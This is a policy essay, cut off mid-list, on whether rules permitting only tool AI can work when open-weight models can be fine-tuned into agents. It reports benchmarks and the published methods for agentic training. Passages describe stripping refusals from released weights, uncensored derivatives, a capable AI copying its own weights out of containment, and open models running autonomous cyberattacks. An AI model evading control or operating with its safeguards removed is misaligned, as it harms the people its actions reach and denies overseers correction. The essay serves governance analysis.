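# Whether rules that allow only tool AI can survive open-weight models and the spread of AI capabilities

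## What a tool-only regime restricts, and the objection from open release

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that stays under human direction, either because it lacks at least one of high capability, high generality and high autonomy, or because its builders can guarantee limits on what it does. Examples include a chess engine and a chatbot that answers questions but leaves any action to the user. Some writers on AI policy want governments to permit tool AI and to forbid or heavily burden systems that are capable, general and autonomous all at once. A set of laws or agreements that does this is called a tool-only regime. The most detailed proposal for one is *Keep the Future Human* (2025), a long essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physics professor affiliated with the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

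Supporters of a tool-only regime count on the fact that the most advanced AI comes from a few companies with very large data centres, which inspectors can find. The main practical objection is that anyone can download a general model that has already been released, train it to act on its own and run it on a machine no regulator knows about. If that is cheap and works well, a law that binds the large developers will not stop the forbidden systems from existing elsewhere. Whether the regime must therefore restrict the release of general models depends on several technical facts and on the regime's exact purpose.

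### Weights, open weights and agents

Most modern AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts those strengths, called weights, each time the model makes a mistake, and produces a file of billions or trillions of numbers. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Copying the file costs almost nothing. Anyone who has it can run the model, and can also change how it behaves by training it further on new examples. This is called fine-tuning, and it can cost far less than the original training.

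Developers choose how much access to give to their models. Some keep a model for internal use. Others offer access through an app or API, and a few let customers fine-tune a model that stays on company servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call these models open source, which is usually wrong because most developers don't release the training data and code.

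The download is the step that matters to a regulator, because nobody can recall the copies afterward. While the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor how customers use the model, filter its output, and withdraw it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual wrongdoers but leaves existing copies in place. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

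A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions and using software tools without a person approving each step. A scaffold, which is ordinary software, lets a model act as an agent. It gives the model a goal and a description of the situation, treats the model's reply as an instruction (such as to open a page or run a program), carries out the instruction, records the result, and gives the model the updated situation. This loop repeats until the model reaches the goal or something breaks. The system is still close to a tool if a person approves every step, but the same weights run as an agent when no one does.

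A scaffold cannot make up for an unreliable model, though. Aguirre calculates that a twenty-step task comes out right only about half the time if each step succeeds 97% of the time, but over 80% of the time if each step succeeds 99% of the time. A small gain per step can therefore turn a poor agent into a useful one. Agentic fine-tuning, which is further training on multi-step tasks, is meant to provide that gain.

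### Aguirre's proposal

Aguirre takes AGI to mean *autonomous* general intelligence, rather than the usual artificial general intelligence. He defines it as the combination of high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of tasks) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). As of March 2025, he wrote, only humans had all three. AlphaFold performs at expert level, but only at predicting protein structures. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. GPT-4 is general, but he classifies it as neither strongly autonomous nor strongly intelligent. He wants governments to prevent the development of full AGI, meaning a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and of superintelligence, which goes beyond that. Systems with two of the three properties would remain legal under heavy supervision. He does not claim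 that tools are harmless, and compares them to a chainsaw and full AGI to a pet tiger.

A system can also count as a tool if it comes with a guarantee. Aguirre asks for the probability of a given failure and a reason to believe that figure, which he hopes mathematical proof will one day provide. Today such proofs work for short programs and simple properties. No such guarantee exists for a large neural network, so in practice the regime has to rely on the system lacking one of the three properties.

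The plan has four parts, two of which concern computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Developers would report any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10^18 FLOP per second. Aguirre equates that running speed with about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 100 of the newer B200s at around $5 million. A cluster of that speed would take roughly four months to perform 10^25 FLOP. He also sets hard caps of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for operation. As of March 2025, no model had reached the training cap.

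The count is cumulative, so a fine-tuned model's total includes that of the model it started from, and a distilled model's total includes that of its teacher, the stronger model whose outputs it learned from. On paper, this stops developers from getting under the cap by splitting a project into a large base model and a small follow-up. Aguirre looks to hardware for enforcement, because a handful of firms design and make nearly all advanced AI chips and could build in locks that need regular permission to stay open. He argues that people can copy software for almost nothing, carry it across borders and alter it instantly, but can do none of this with chips. This is a good reason to regulate chips, but it also leads to the objection from open release, because released weights are software with these same properties.

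The third part would make anyone who builds or operates a system with all three properties strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm it causes whether or not a court finds them at fault. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. Under the safe harbours, a developer would face only ordinary fault-based liability if its system is weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable, or if it uses no more than a tenth of the computation the caps allow.

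The wording of two of these harbours matters a good deal for open release. Aguirre calls a system passive only if it has very little ability to carry out complex tasks without direct human control "even under modest modification". A chat model that a stranger could turn into an agent with a scaffold and some fine-tuning fails that test, whatever its developer intended. The harbour for low computation is much looser, because a developer who stayed under 10^26 FLOP could claim it with a credible estimate of the total, however autonomous its model is.

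The last part is a tiered licensing system. In the table below, a safety case is a documented argument that a system's risks stay within a stated bound.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
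| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case with guaranteed bounds, a kill switch nobody can remove, robustness to malicious use |
| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited until states agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until states agree to lift the cap |

Aguirre defines strong autonomy to include systems that people can *easily make* autonomous. An expert-level general model with public weights would therefore tend to fall in RT-3, even if its developer released it only to answer questions. It is hard to see how any developer could promise an irremovable kill switch in weights that anyone can edit. The proposal's definitions thus come close to banning open weights for capable general models, although no clause does so explicitly.

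Aguirre lists GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy, but he also notes that people can make language models into agents with wrappers. Both are true only because GPT-4 made a bad agent. Aguirre more or less concedes this when he writes that general AI has stayed tool-like partly by design but largely because the systems were not competent enough for complex actions. Passivity that comes from incompetence goes away as models improve, even if no one decides to remove it.

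### What Aguirre concedes about release

Aguirre recognizes these problems and makes several concessions, most of them in footnotes. He writes that open-weight models should get no exemption from safety criteria, and that regulators should assume users will remove every guardrail they can, such as a trained refusal to help with weapons. He adds that closed models will also spread unless there is very high assurance that their developers can keep them secure.

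*Engineering the future*, the chapter on tool AI in *Keep The Future Human*, calls for strong restrictions on what developers may release to the public, comparable to those on the details of nuclear and explosive technology. The essay also predicts that any level of AI capability that someone develops will proliferate in the long run, "since ultimately it is software, and useful". Society will need defences against what spreads, and does not have them yet. The essay predicts that compute caps, too, will become harder to maintain as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Together, these passages describe a plan to gain time, and it seems fair to judge it by how much time it gains.

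Aguirre's most damaging concession is that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He writes that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others. As possible remedies, he mentions training "myopic" models with a limited ability to plan, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. But an oracle's reluctance looks like another guardrail, and he presumes that guardrails on public weights will not last. A myopic model is more promising, unless further training can simply teach it to plan.

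Restricting release has drawbacks, and Aguirre acknowledges some of them. Open weights are often proposed as a way to keep a few companies or governments from holding all the power over AI, and he sees an "acute tension" between that approach and human control. He also doubts that open models would break up concentration any better than open operating systems did against Microsoft, Apple and Google, and suggests public and nonprofit development instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a longer list of benefits from open weights: outside researchers can test the models, speakers of neglected languages can adapt them, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and poorer regions get access they could not otherwise afford. Proposals for graded release, including *Beyond the Binary* (2026), aim to preserve some of these benefits.

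*Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), which Aguirre published on the commentary site AI Frontiers five months after the essay, argues that AGI, once built, would not stay contained. Someone might release it on purpose. Mark Zuckerberg declared in early 2024 that Meta would build AGI and open-source it, and representatives of the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a similar intention a year later. Others might leak or steal it, and a capable enough system might copy its own weights elsewhere. Users would then remove the guardrails, as they have with Meta's Llama models. "Uncensored" versions appeared shortly after each release, and removing Llama 2's safety features took about $200 in server fees.

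He distinguishes two resulting dangers. One is misuse, in which criminals, terrorists and rogue states gain a staff of experts without scruples. The other is an AGI that obeys nobody, gathers resources and multiplies, which he compares to an invasive species such as the cane toad or kudzu. The evidence for these steps is uneven. The $200 figure covers removing refusals, not the separate job of making a model competent at long tasks. The invasive species comparison is an analogy, and it concerns full AGI, which nobody had released.

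Aguirre concludes that nobody should build AGI until they can keep it under control. He therefore treats the ease of copying models as a reason for the regime, while critics treat it as a reason the regime will fail. Both could be right, because a compute cap applies before a model exists and release matters afterwards. The hard case is a general, capable model that the regime would have allowed, which is passive when released but which someone turns into an agent a month later.

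### The objection in four premises

Versions of the objection are common. By design, according to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, open-weight AI is outside centralised control. A forum post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, makes the narrower point that trained-in guardrails offer "little to no defense" once a model is open. Laid out as an argument, the objection runs:

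1. The weights of capable general models are already public, and nobody can recall them.
2. People who hold such weights can turn them into agents cheaply.
3. They can do this outside the regulated perimeter, that is, beyond the developers, data centres and services that the regime can inspect and sanction.
4. The resulting agents are the kind of system the regime exists to prevent.

Therefore the regime cannot do its job, at least while it leaves the weights of general models free.

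The first premise covers both past and future releases. Existing releases are permanent, but if new ones stopped, the available open models would fall further behind closed models for as long as those kept improving. An inventory of the agentic open-weight models in circulation is evidence about past releases. Future releases depend on whether a ban on distributing weights can be enforced and on what states outside an agreement keep publishing.

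Experiments can measure how many resources it takes to convert a question-answering model into an agent, the subject of premise 2. The evidence comes from attempts to train such models to act, from the methods and training environments that researchers have published, and from efforts to build weights that resist this training. If developers release models that already work as agents, no conversion is needed and the premise is trivially true.

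Premise 3 groups together several activities that need very different amounts of computation. Running a model takes far less than training a new one, with fine-tuning in between, so the premise could be true of running models but false of training them. Whether it holds for each activity depends mostly on what ordinary hardware can do and how fast training costs fall. Even an agent on a private machine may have to rent servers, open accounts or move money, and if it relies on identifiable companies for those services, it is not wholly outside the regulatory perimeter.

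The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. Aguirre's gate is meant to stop AI at the level of top human experts. An agent built on last year's open model may be general and autonomous but fall well short of that level, and a regime that fails to stop it can still achieve its aim. This offers little reassurance if the frontier keeps advancing, because open models lag it by less than a year. If a cap stopped the frontier from advancing, open models would catch up and then stop too, unless better algorithms took them past the cap. The level of the cap would therefore determine how dangerous unregulated agents could become. Studies of the lag, and of whether controlling only the most capable models is enough, bear on this premise.

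### Three aims that the objection affects differently

"The kind of system the regime exists to prevent" is ambiguous, because a tool-only regime can have at least three purposes.

The objection matters least for the aim of preventing superintelligence. Converting a downloaded model into an agent adds autonomy and perhaps some skill, but superintelligence, according to Aguirre, takes enormous computation, which the cap would still limit. A draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, has the same aim, as does *A Narrow Path*, a more centralised plan to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Better algorithms could weaken the cap, however. One commenter on *A Narrow Path* objected that monitoring large data centres does not easily block improvements in method. Unregulated agents that are good at research could contribute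 to those improvements.

The objection is most direct against the aim of preventing capable autonomous agents, where all four premises apply. But strict liability would still deter companies from selling such agents to millions of customers, so the regime might keep them rare without eliminating them. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm one agent can do and whether it can copy itself.

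The objection does not need premise 2 when the aim is to limit misuse. Even if that premise were false, this aim would fail, because a passive model without its refusals may be good enough for someone who wants help with malware or a pathogen. Aguirre calls for restrictions on public release in his discussion of misuse, and he would put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive. According to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. That would be a reason to restrict the weights of some general models, even if the other two aims did not require it. Restricting general models would not deal with the virology model, which is a tool by any definition.

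## The agentic open-weight models already in circulation

The best open-weight models of 2024 mostly answered questions. By late 2026, several companies were publishing the weights of models they had trained to act as agents. The second premise of the objection needs little argument for those models, because anyone with enough hardware can put one in a scaffold and run it as an agent.

### From chat models to agents

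According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a comparison of models on unusual machine-learning problems, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave the public an open-weight chat model roughly at the level of GPT-4 in July 2024, more than a year after GPT-4 launched. The gap was shorter for reasoning models, which work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open reasoning model.

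R1 drew a lot of attention but was not very useful for practical work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used it for anything economically valuable. That is probably an exaggeration, but they are right to contrast R1 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two models from the summer of 2026 that they judge able to do many of the coding and agentic tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

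Open-weight developers turned to agentic models in mid-2025. In July the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 and its rival Z.ai released GLM-4.5, both trained to call software tools. OpenAI followed in August with gpt-oss. By the first half of 2026, a new contender for best open model appeared every month or two. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a paid service on 16 July 2026 and released the weights later. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described the reaction to the launch as awe in the industry and alarm in Washington.

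The releases have continued since October. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and put the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Meta released Muse Spark Open, designed for agentic work and programming, but kept its stronger Muse Wonder closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* also mentions Large 4, a trillion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. Nvidia and the American startup Reflection published open models for businesses in the same week, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. Xiaomi has its own series, MiMo. Chinese companies still make most of the strongest open models, but the supply no longer depends on one firm or one country.

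A model's parameters are essentially its weights, and the largest of these models use only a fraction of them at a time. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active for any given piece of text, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The total mainly determines how much memory a machine needs to run the model, and the active count mainly determines how much arithmetic the machine does.

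No agentic test covers every model in the table below. For the earlier ones it gives the Capabilities Index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one scale of general ability. Later rows can be compared through tests that neighbouring models share:

- PortBench asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, built it and keeps it private.
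- The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs it, and the score is the average step a model reaches.
- DeepSWE is a software engineering test. The two scores come from runs with the same scaffold, as reported in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report.

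| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters: total (active) | Licence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 5 Aug 2025 | 117 billion (5 billion) | Unrestricted | Epoch index 140.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | 30 Sept 2025 | about 355 billion (32 billion) | Unrestricted | Epoch index 141.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 6 Nov 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | Restricted use | Epoch index 145.6 |
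| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1 Dec 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion) | Unrestricted | Epoch index 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 20 Apr 2026 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | Unrestricted | Epoch index 151.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Apr 2026 | – | – | PortBench 44% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | – | – | PortBench 42%; The Last Ones, step 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Own licence | The Last Ones, step 17; DeepSWE 69% |
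| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 4 Sept 2026 | – | Own licence | DeepSWE 69% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 4 Nov 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Own licence | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 65.7% (Moonshot's own figure) |

A dash stands for a missing figure.

The newer licences are stricter than the old ones, but only about commercial use. The Kimi K3 licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. According to TechInformed, companies that sell access to it may need a separate agreement, and large products must display its name, but neither condition applies to internal use. For K3.1 Pro, the agreement is required above $20 million in yearly revenue. Someone who wants to run an unsupervised agent on a private server does not need an agreement.

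### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January, meaning that they matched closed models released about four months earlier. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found a gap of three months and 7 points. Open models were therefore improving about as fast as closed ones without catching up.

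Kimi K2.6 shows how uncertain these lag estimates are. It scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it in April 2026. GPT-5.1 had fallen just short of that score in mid-November 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro passed it days later, which suggests a lag of five months. But Epoch's confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the low end, GPT-5 had already matched it in August 2025, eight months earlier. At the high end, K2.6 would beat Claude Opus 4.7, released four days before it. Some of this uncertainty probably shifts every model's score together, so the lag should be less uncertain than the individual scores. Even so, the difference between a three-month lag and a four-month lag doesn't mean much.

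Estimates from single domains vary more. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also warns that its hacking results don't support conclusions about other abilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gave a lag of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities and listed GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

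Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones from the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time, which is closer to what makes a good agent. It puts the lag at about 4.4 months, which means the leading closed models handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the closed lead at about six months and says it has held for several years. Six months is a reasonable middle figure for 2026, but the lead was more than a year when Llama 3.1 405B appeared, so it has not been constant.

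### Why the lag can mislead

CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro are the clearest reason to think the real gap is larger. The model looked about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. But CAISI found a lag of about eight months on its own suite, which it fixed in advance and which includes private tests.

GLM-5.2 shows a similar split between public and private tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, while GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On the private PortBench, the scores were 42% and 78%. Developers can train toward a public test, deliberately or because its problems have leaked into their data, but this is harder with a private one. Some public tests have also become too easy to distinguish between strong models. On one set of competition mathematics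 problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro nearly equals Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench deserves the same caution until someone else has run the comparison.

The lag also measures how long ago closed models had the capabilities open models have now, which doesn't predict when open models will reach today's frontier. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, with a score of 51 on a composite index, while the best closed model scored 60. AISI makes a related point about hacking. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it had ever measured, and the speed with which open models matched earlier systems doesn't predict whether they will repeat those jumps.

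For someone with bad intentions, however, the practical gap between GLM-5.2 and the closed models is narrower than the one CAISI measured. CAISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but customers get the models with the safeguards on. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits, and whoever hosts it can remove any refusals it does have. It may even be more useful than a closed model for requests that the closed model's filters catch.

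The open models were also cheaper to run. An attempt at The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro got less far than the others, and more attempts don't help with a step that a model cannot do at all. But on tasks where a model succeeds occasionally, low costs let its user keep trying. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them, while their users can spend as long as they like doing so.

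For a tool-only regime, how capable these agents are matters more than how far they lag. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed the whole of The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack, in one of ten attempts. The agencies concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it a way in. The simulation has no active defenders and contains a deliberate path to the goal, so completing it is much easier than breaking into a bank's network. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had built working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

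### The stock of copies

凤凰网 reports that by late 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 3 million public models, over 170,000 of them derived from Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, lists 410,100 downloads for GLM-5.3 in about its first week.

These figures show that the popular models have spread far beyond their publishers' control, but they don't count agents or even independent copies. One cloud company may download the same files many times, and one downloaded copy may serve thousands of people. Most of the 3 million models are small or obsolete. Some derivatives are complete sets of altered weights, while others are small add-on files that work only with the original. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that thousands of the derivatives are versions of advanced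 models deliberately modified to remove their refusals, including hundreds made from gpt-oss.

A government can restrict access to a closed model. In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep non-Americans from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its most powerful models. Anthropic had no good way to screen its users, so it took both offline, Dawn reported. No customer in any country could use them during the withdrawal.

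Suppose Z.ai received a similar order for GLM-5.2, which it released the same month. It could shut down its own service and delete its page on Hugging Face. CAISI would still have the weights, because it downloaded them to its own servers for testing, and so would everyone else who had done the same. Independent hosting companies also keep copies of such models. Epoch, for example, ran GLM-4.7 through Together and Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks. Meta's Muse Spark Open is available from Google, Amazon and the Dutch company Nebius as well as from Hugging Face. A court could order these companies to delete their files, but it would have to find the private holders before it could order them to do the same, and any of them could upload the model again under another name.

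Withdrawing a model ends official updates and makes it harder to find, and probably works best on the largest models. Kimi K3 fills about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte per weight, so people will have kept far fewer copies of it than of a model that fits on a laptop. An order in the first hours after release might catch most of those copies. After a few weeks there is little chance of that, and a single surviving copy is enough for the model to spread again.

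### What a regime adopted now would inherit

If every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, anyone with the hardware could still run agents roughly as capable as the best closed models of the first half of 2026, though somewhat less capable on long or unfamiliar tasks. That level would rise as people trained the existing weights further and wrote better scaffolds for them, and running the models would get cheaper.

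These agents are not AGI as Aguirre defines it, so rules meant only to prevent AGI could allow them. But they are general, and a user can easily make them autonomous, so they would fall into at least tier RT-2 of his licensing scheme, which sets conditions before training and again before deployment. The models already in circulation have been trained and deployed, so it is too late to apply either set of conditions to them.

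Some of them might not have triggered his reporting rule either. Epoch estimates that gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 each took between 4 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about half his threshold of 10^25. His rule counts computation cumulatively, so the totals would be higher if any of the developers had trained on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch's estimates for K2.5 and its contemporaries are also rough. Still, K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, less than 2 points below GPT-5, with under a tenth of the training computation by Epoch's estimate.

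Halting further releases would still keep considerable capability out of circulation. On The Last Ones, the best American models reached step 28.5 on average, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3. In tests of exploiting flaws in Chrome's engine for running web code, the American models gained full control in about 20 of 41 cases and K3 in none. Kimi K3.1 Pro may already have narrowed the gap. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from that model's training to limit misuse, but it reports that the released version still solves 81% of the problems on a hard exploit benchmark, compared with 90.5% for the version without that restriction.

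## How a released model that answers questions is trained to act

Several of the strongest open-weight models are already agents when they are released. Training a passive model to act still matters, though, because the rules might allow passive general models and because people who hold older weights can keep training them.

Turning a model that answers questions into one that acts takes up to three stages: adding a scaffold, supervised training on recordings of successful work, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks and a program scores the results. Much of the published evidence comes from software engineering, because a computer can easily check whether a repaired program works.

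### The scaffold loop

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a coding agent whose scaffold permits four actions: run a command, search the code, edit a file, and finish. (The agent is unrelated to the DeepSWE test.) To fix a bug, the model writes some reasoning and then names an action, such as a search for the faulty function, and the scaffold carries out that action in an isolated copy of the project.

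At step t, the model chooses action a_t based on the whole record so far, o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, …, o_t, where each o is an observation. The computer's response to a_t becomes the next observation, o_(t+1). In a simple scaffold, this record is the model's only memory of the job, so an unfinished run has to end when the record exceeds the model's input limit.

A different scaffold can greatly improve a model's results without any further training. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 relatively easy bugs. The model fixed 3% of them with a general scaffold that left all the planning to it. With a scaffold that split the work into fixed stages, also without training, it fixed 19%, which is more than the 15.3% it reached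 in the general scaffold after training.

Someone who knows in advance what steps a job takes can write much of the planning into ordinary software. The resulting agent is fairly narrow and may fail on a problem that doesn't fit those steps. An agent that can handle unfamiliar work has to plan for itself, and the untrained model was bad at this. On 29% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, it got stuck repeating the same action.

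### Training on recorded successes

The simplest way to train a released model to act is to have it imitate a stronger one. A researcher collects tasks that come with automatic tests, runs the stronger model on them in a scaffold, and discards every run that fails. The researcher then trains the released model on the remaining runs, adjusting its weights to make the stronger model's actions more probable at each step.

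Pan and colleagues built 2,438 such tasks from 11 Python projects. They collected 491 successful runs from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaging about 19 turns. Training on these runs raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%.

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) got much better results from the same starting model by using more data. The team made 50,000 tasks for $1,360, mostly by introducing bugs into working code and keeping those that broke a test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then made 17,906 attempts, of which 36% succeeded. The team trained the starting model on 5,016 of the successes, with at most three per task, because training on repeated successes at easy tasks made the model worse. The trained model's score rose by 33 points to 40.2%.

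Both projects used closed models as teachers. This might have given a tool-only regime some leverage, since a company that runs a closed model can watch for customers who collect thousands of agent runs. The alternative, training a model on its own successful runs, looked poor at first. When Pan and colleagues added 868 of these runs to their model's training data, its score on SWE-bench Lite fell from 15.3% to 8.7%.

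That leverage is mostly gone. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded 71,498 successful runs from DeepSeek-V3.2, which anyone can download, and trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on them. The Qwen3 model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 22% to 64%. They used a closed model, Gemini 3 Pro, to write the task descriptions because they found its descriptions more consistent and less likely to give away the solution. An open model could also write them, though probably somewhat less well.

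### Reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher. The model attempts each task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training updates the weights to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In Together AI's experiment, an attempt scored 1 if the repaired code passed the tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise.

The best-known algorithm for this is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task by computing an advantage:

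A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the words and commands in the two successful attempts and lowers it for those in the other six. It limits how much one batch can change the model and ignores text returned by tools, since the model didn't write it.

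If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. For a model that succeeds with probability q on each attempt, the chance of this is q^8 + (1 − q)^8. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, calculate that it is 43% when q is 0.1 and 66% when q is 0.05.

Their remedy is to give partial credit, so an attempt that passes 3 of 12 tests of the requested change scores 0.25. This lets the algorithm rank attempts even when none is fully right. But an attempt that breaks anything that worked before scores zero, however many of those tests it passes, because the model could otherwise learn to add new features at the expense of old ones.

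Researchers also disagree about whether the formula should divide by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to rare outcomes. With the division, a lone success among eight attempts gets +2.65, while each of four successes gets +1. Together AI left the division out, as did *Arctic-SWE* (2026), an experiment on a very small model, but Mehta and colleagues kept it. All three runs improved their models, so the method seems to work either way.

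### The published results

The table gives the scores on SWE-bench Verified, for one attempt per bug. A dash stands for a missing figure.

| Experiment | Starting model | Tasks | Training | Hardware and time | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, Dec 2024 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 2,438 | 491 recorded runs | 2 to 8 H100s | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, Apr 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50,000 (8,686 used) | 5,016 recorded runs | – | 6.8% | 40.2% |
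| Together AI, July 2025 | Qwen3-32B | 4,500 | Reinforcement learning | 64 H100s, six days | 23% | 42% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Feb 2026 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25,000 | 71,498 recorded runs | – | 22% | 64% |
| *Arctic-SWE*, Oct 2026 | Qwen3.5-4B | 3,606 | Reinforcement learning | – | 47.4% | 62.0% |

These scores are only roughly comparable. The scaffold alone can change a result by several points. *Arctic-SWE* cites a rival agent, FrogNano, that scored 61.5% in one scaffold and 56.4% in another. SWE-bench Verified is also public, so some of the starting models may have been trained on its bugs.

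Even so, old weights have become more useful as training data and methods improved. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B didn't change between December 2024 and April 2025, but the score that outsiders could get from it nearly doubled. *OpenSWE*, which describes a later collection of training tasks, reports 62.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model of the same Qwen2.5 generation. If that result holds up, supervised training on better data roughly tripled the score that Pan and colleagues got from weights of the same size and generation. A regulator who tested such a model at release would have badly underestimated how well it could later be trained to act as an agent.

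The largest recent experiment used a much stronger model. Mehta and colleagues, who work at the data company Surge AI, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks that experts had written. They ran the training on 64 of Nvidia's H200 chips. They also left the original weights alone and trained only a small add-on, which keeps the job manageable. The model improved on all six tests they tried:

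- from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of bugs
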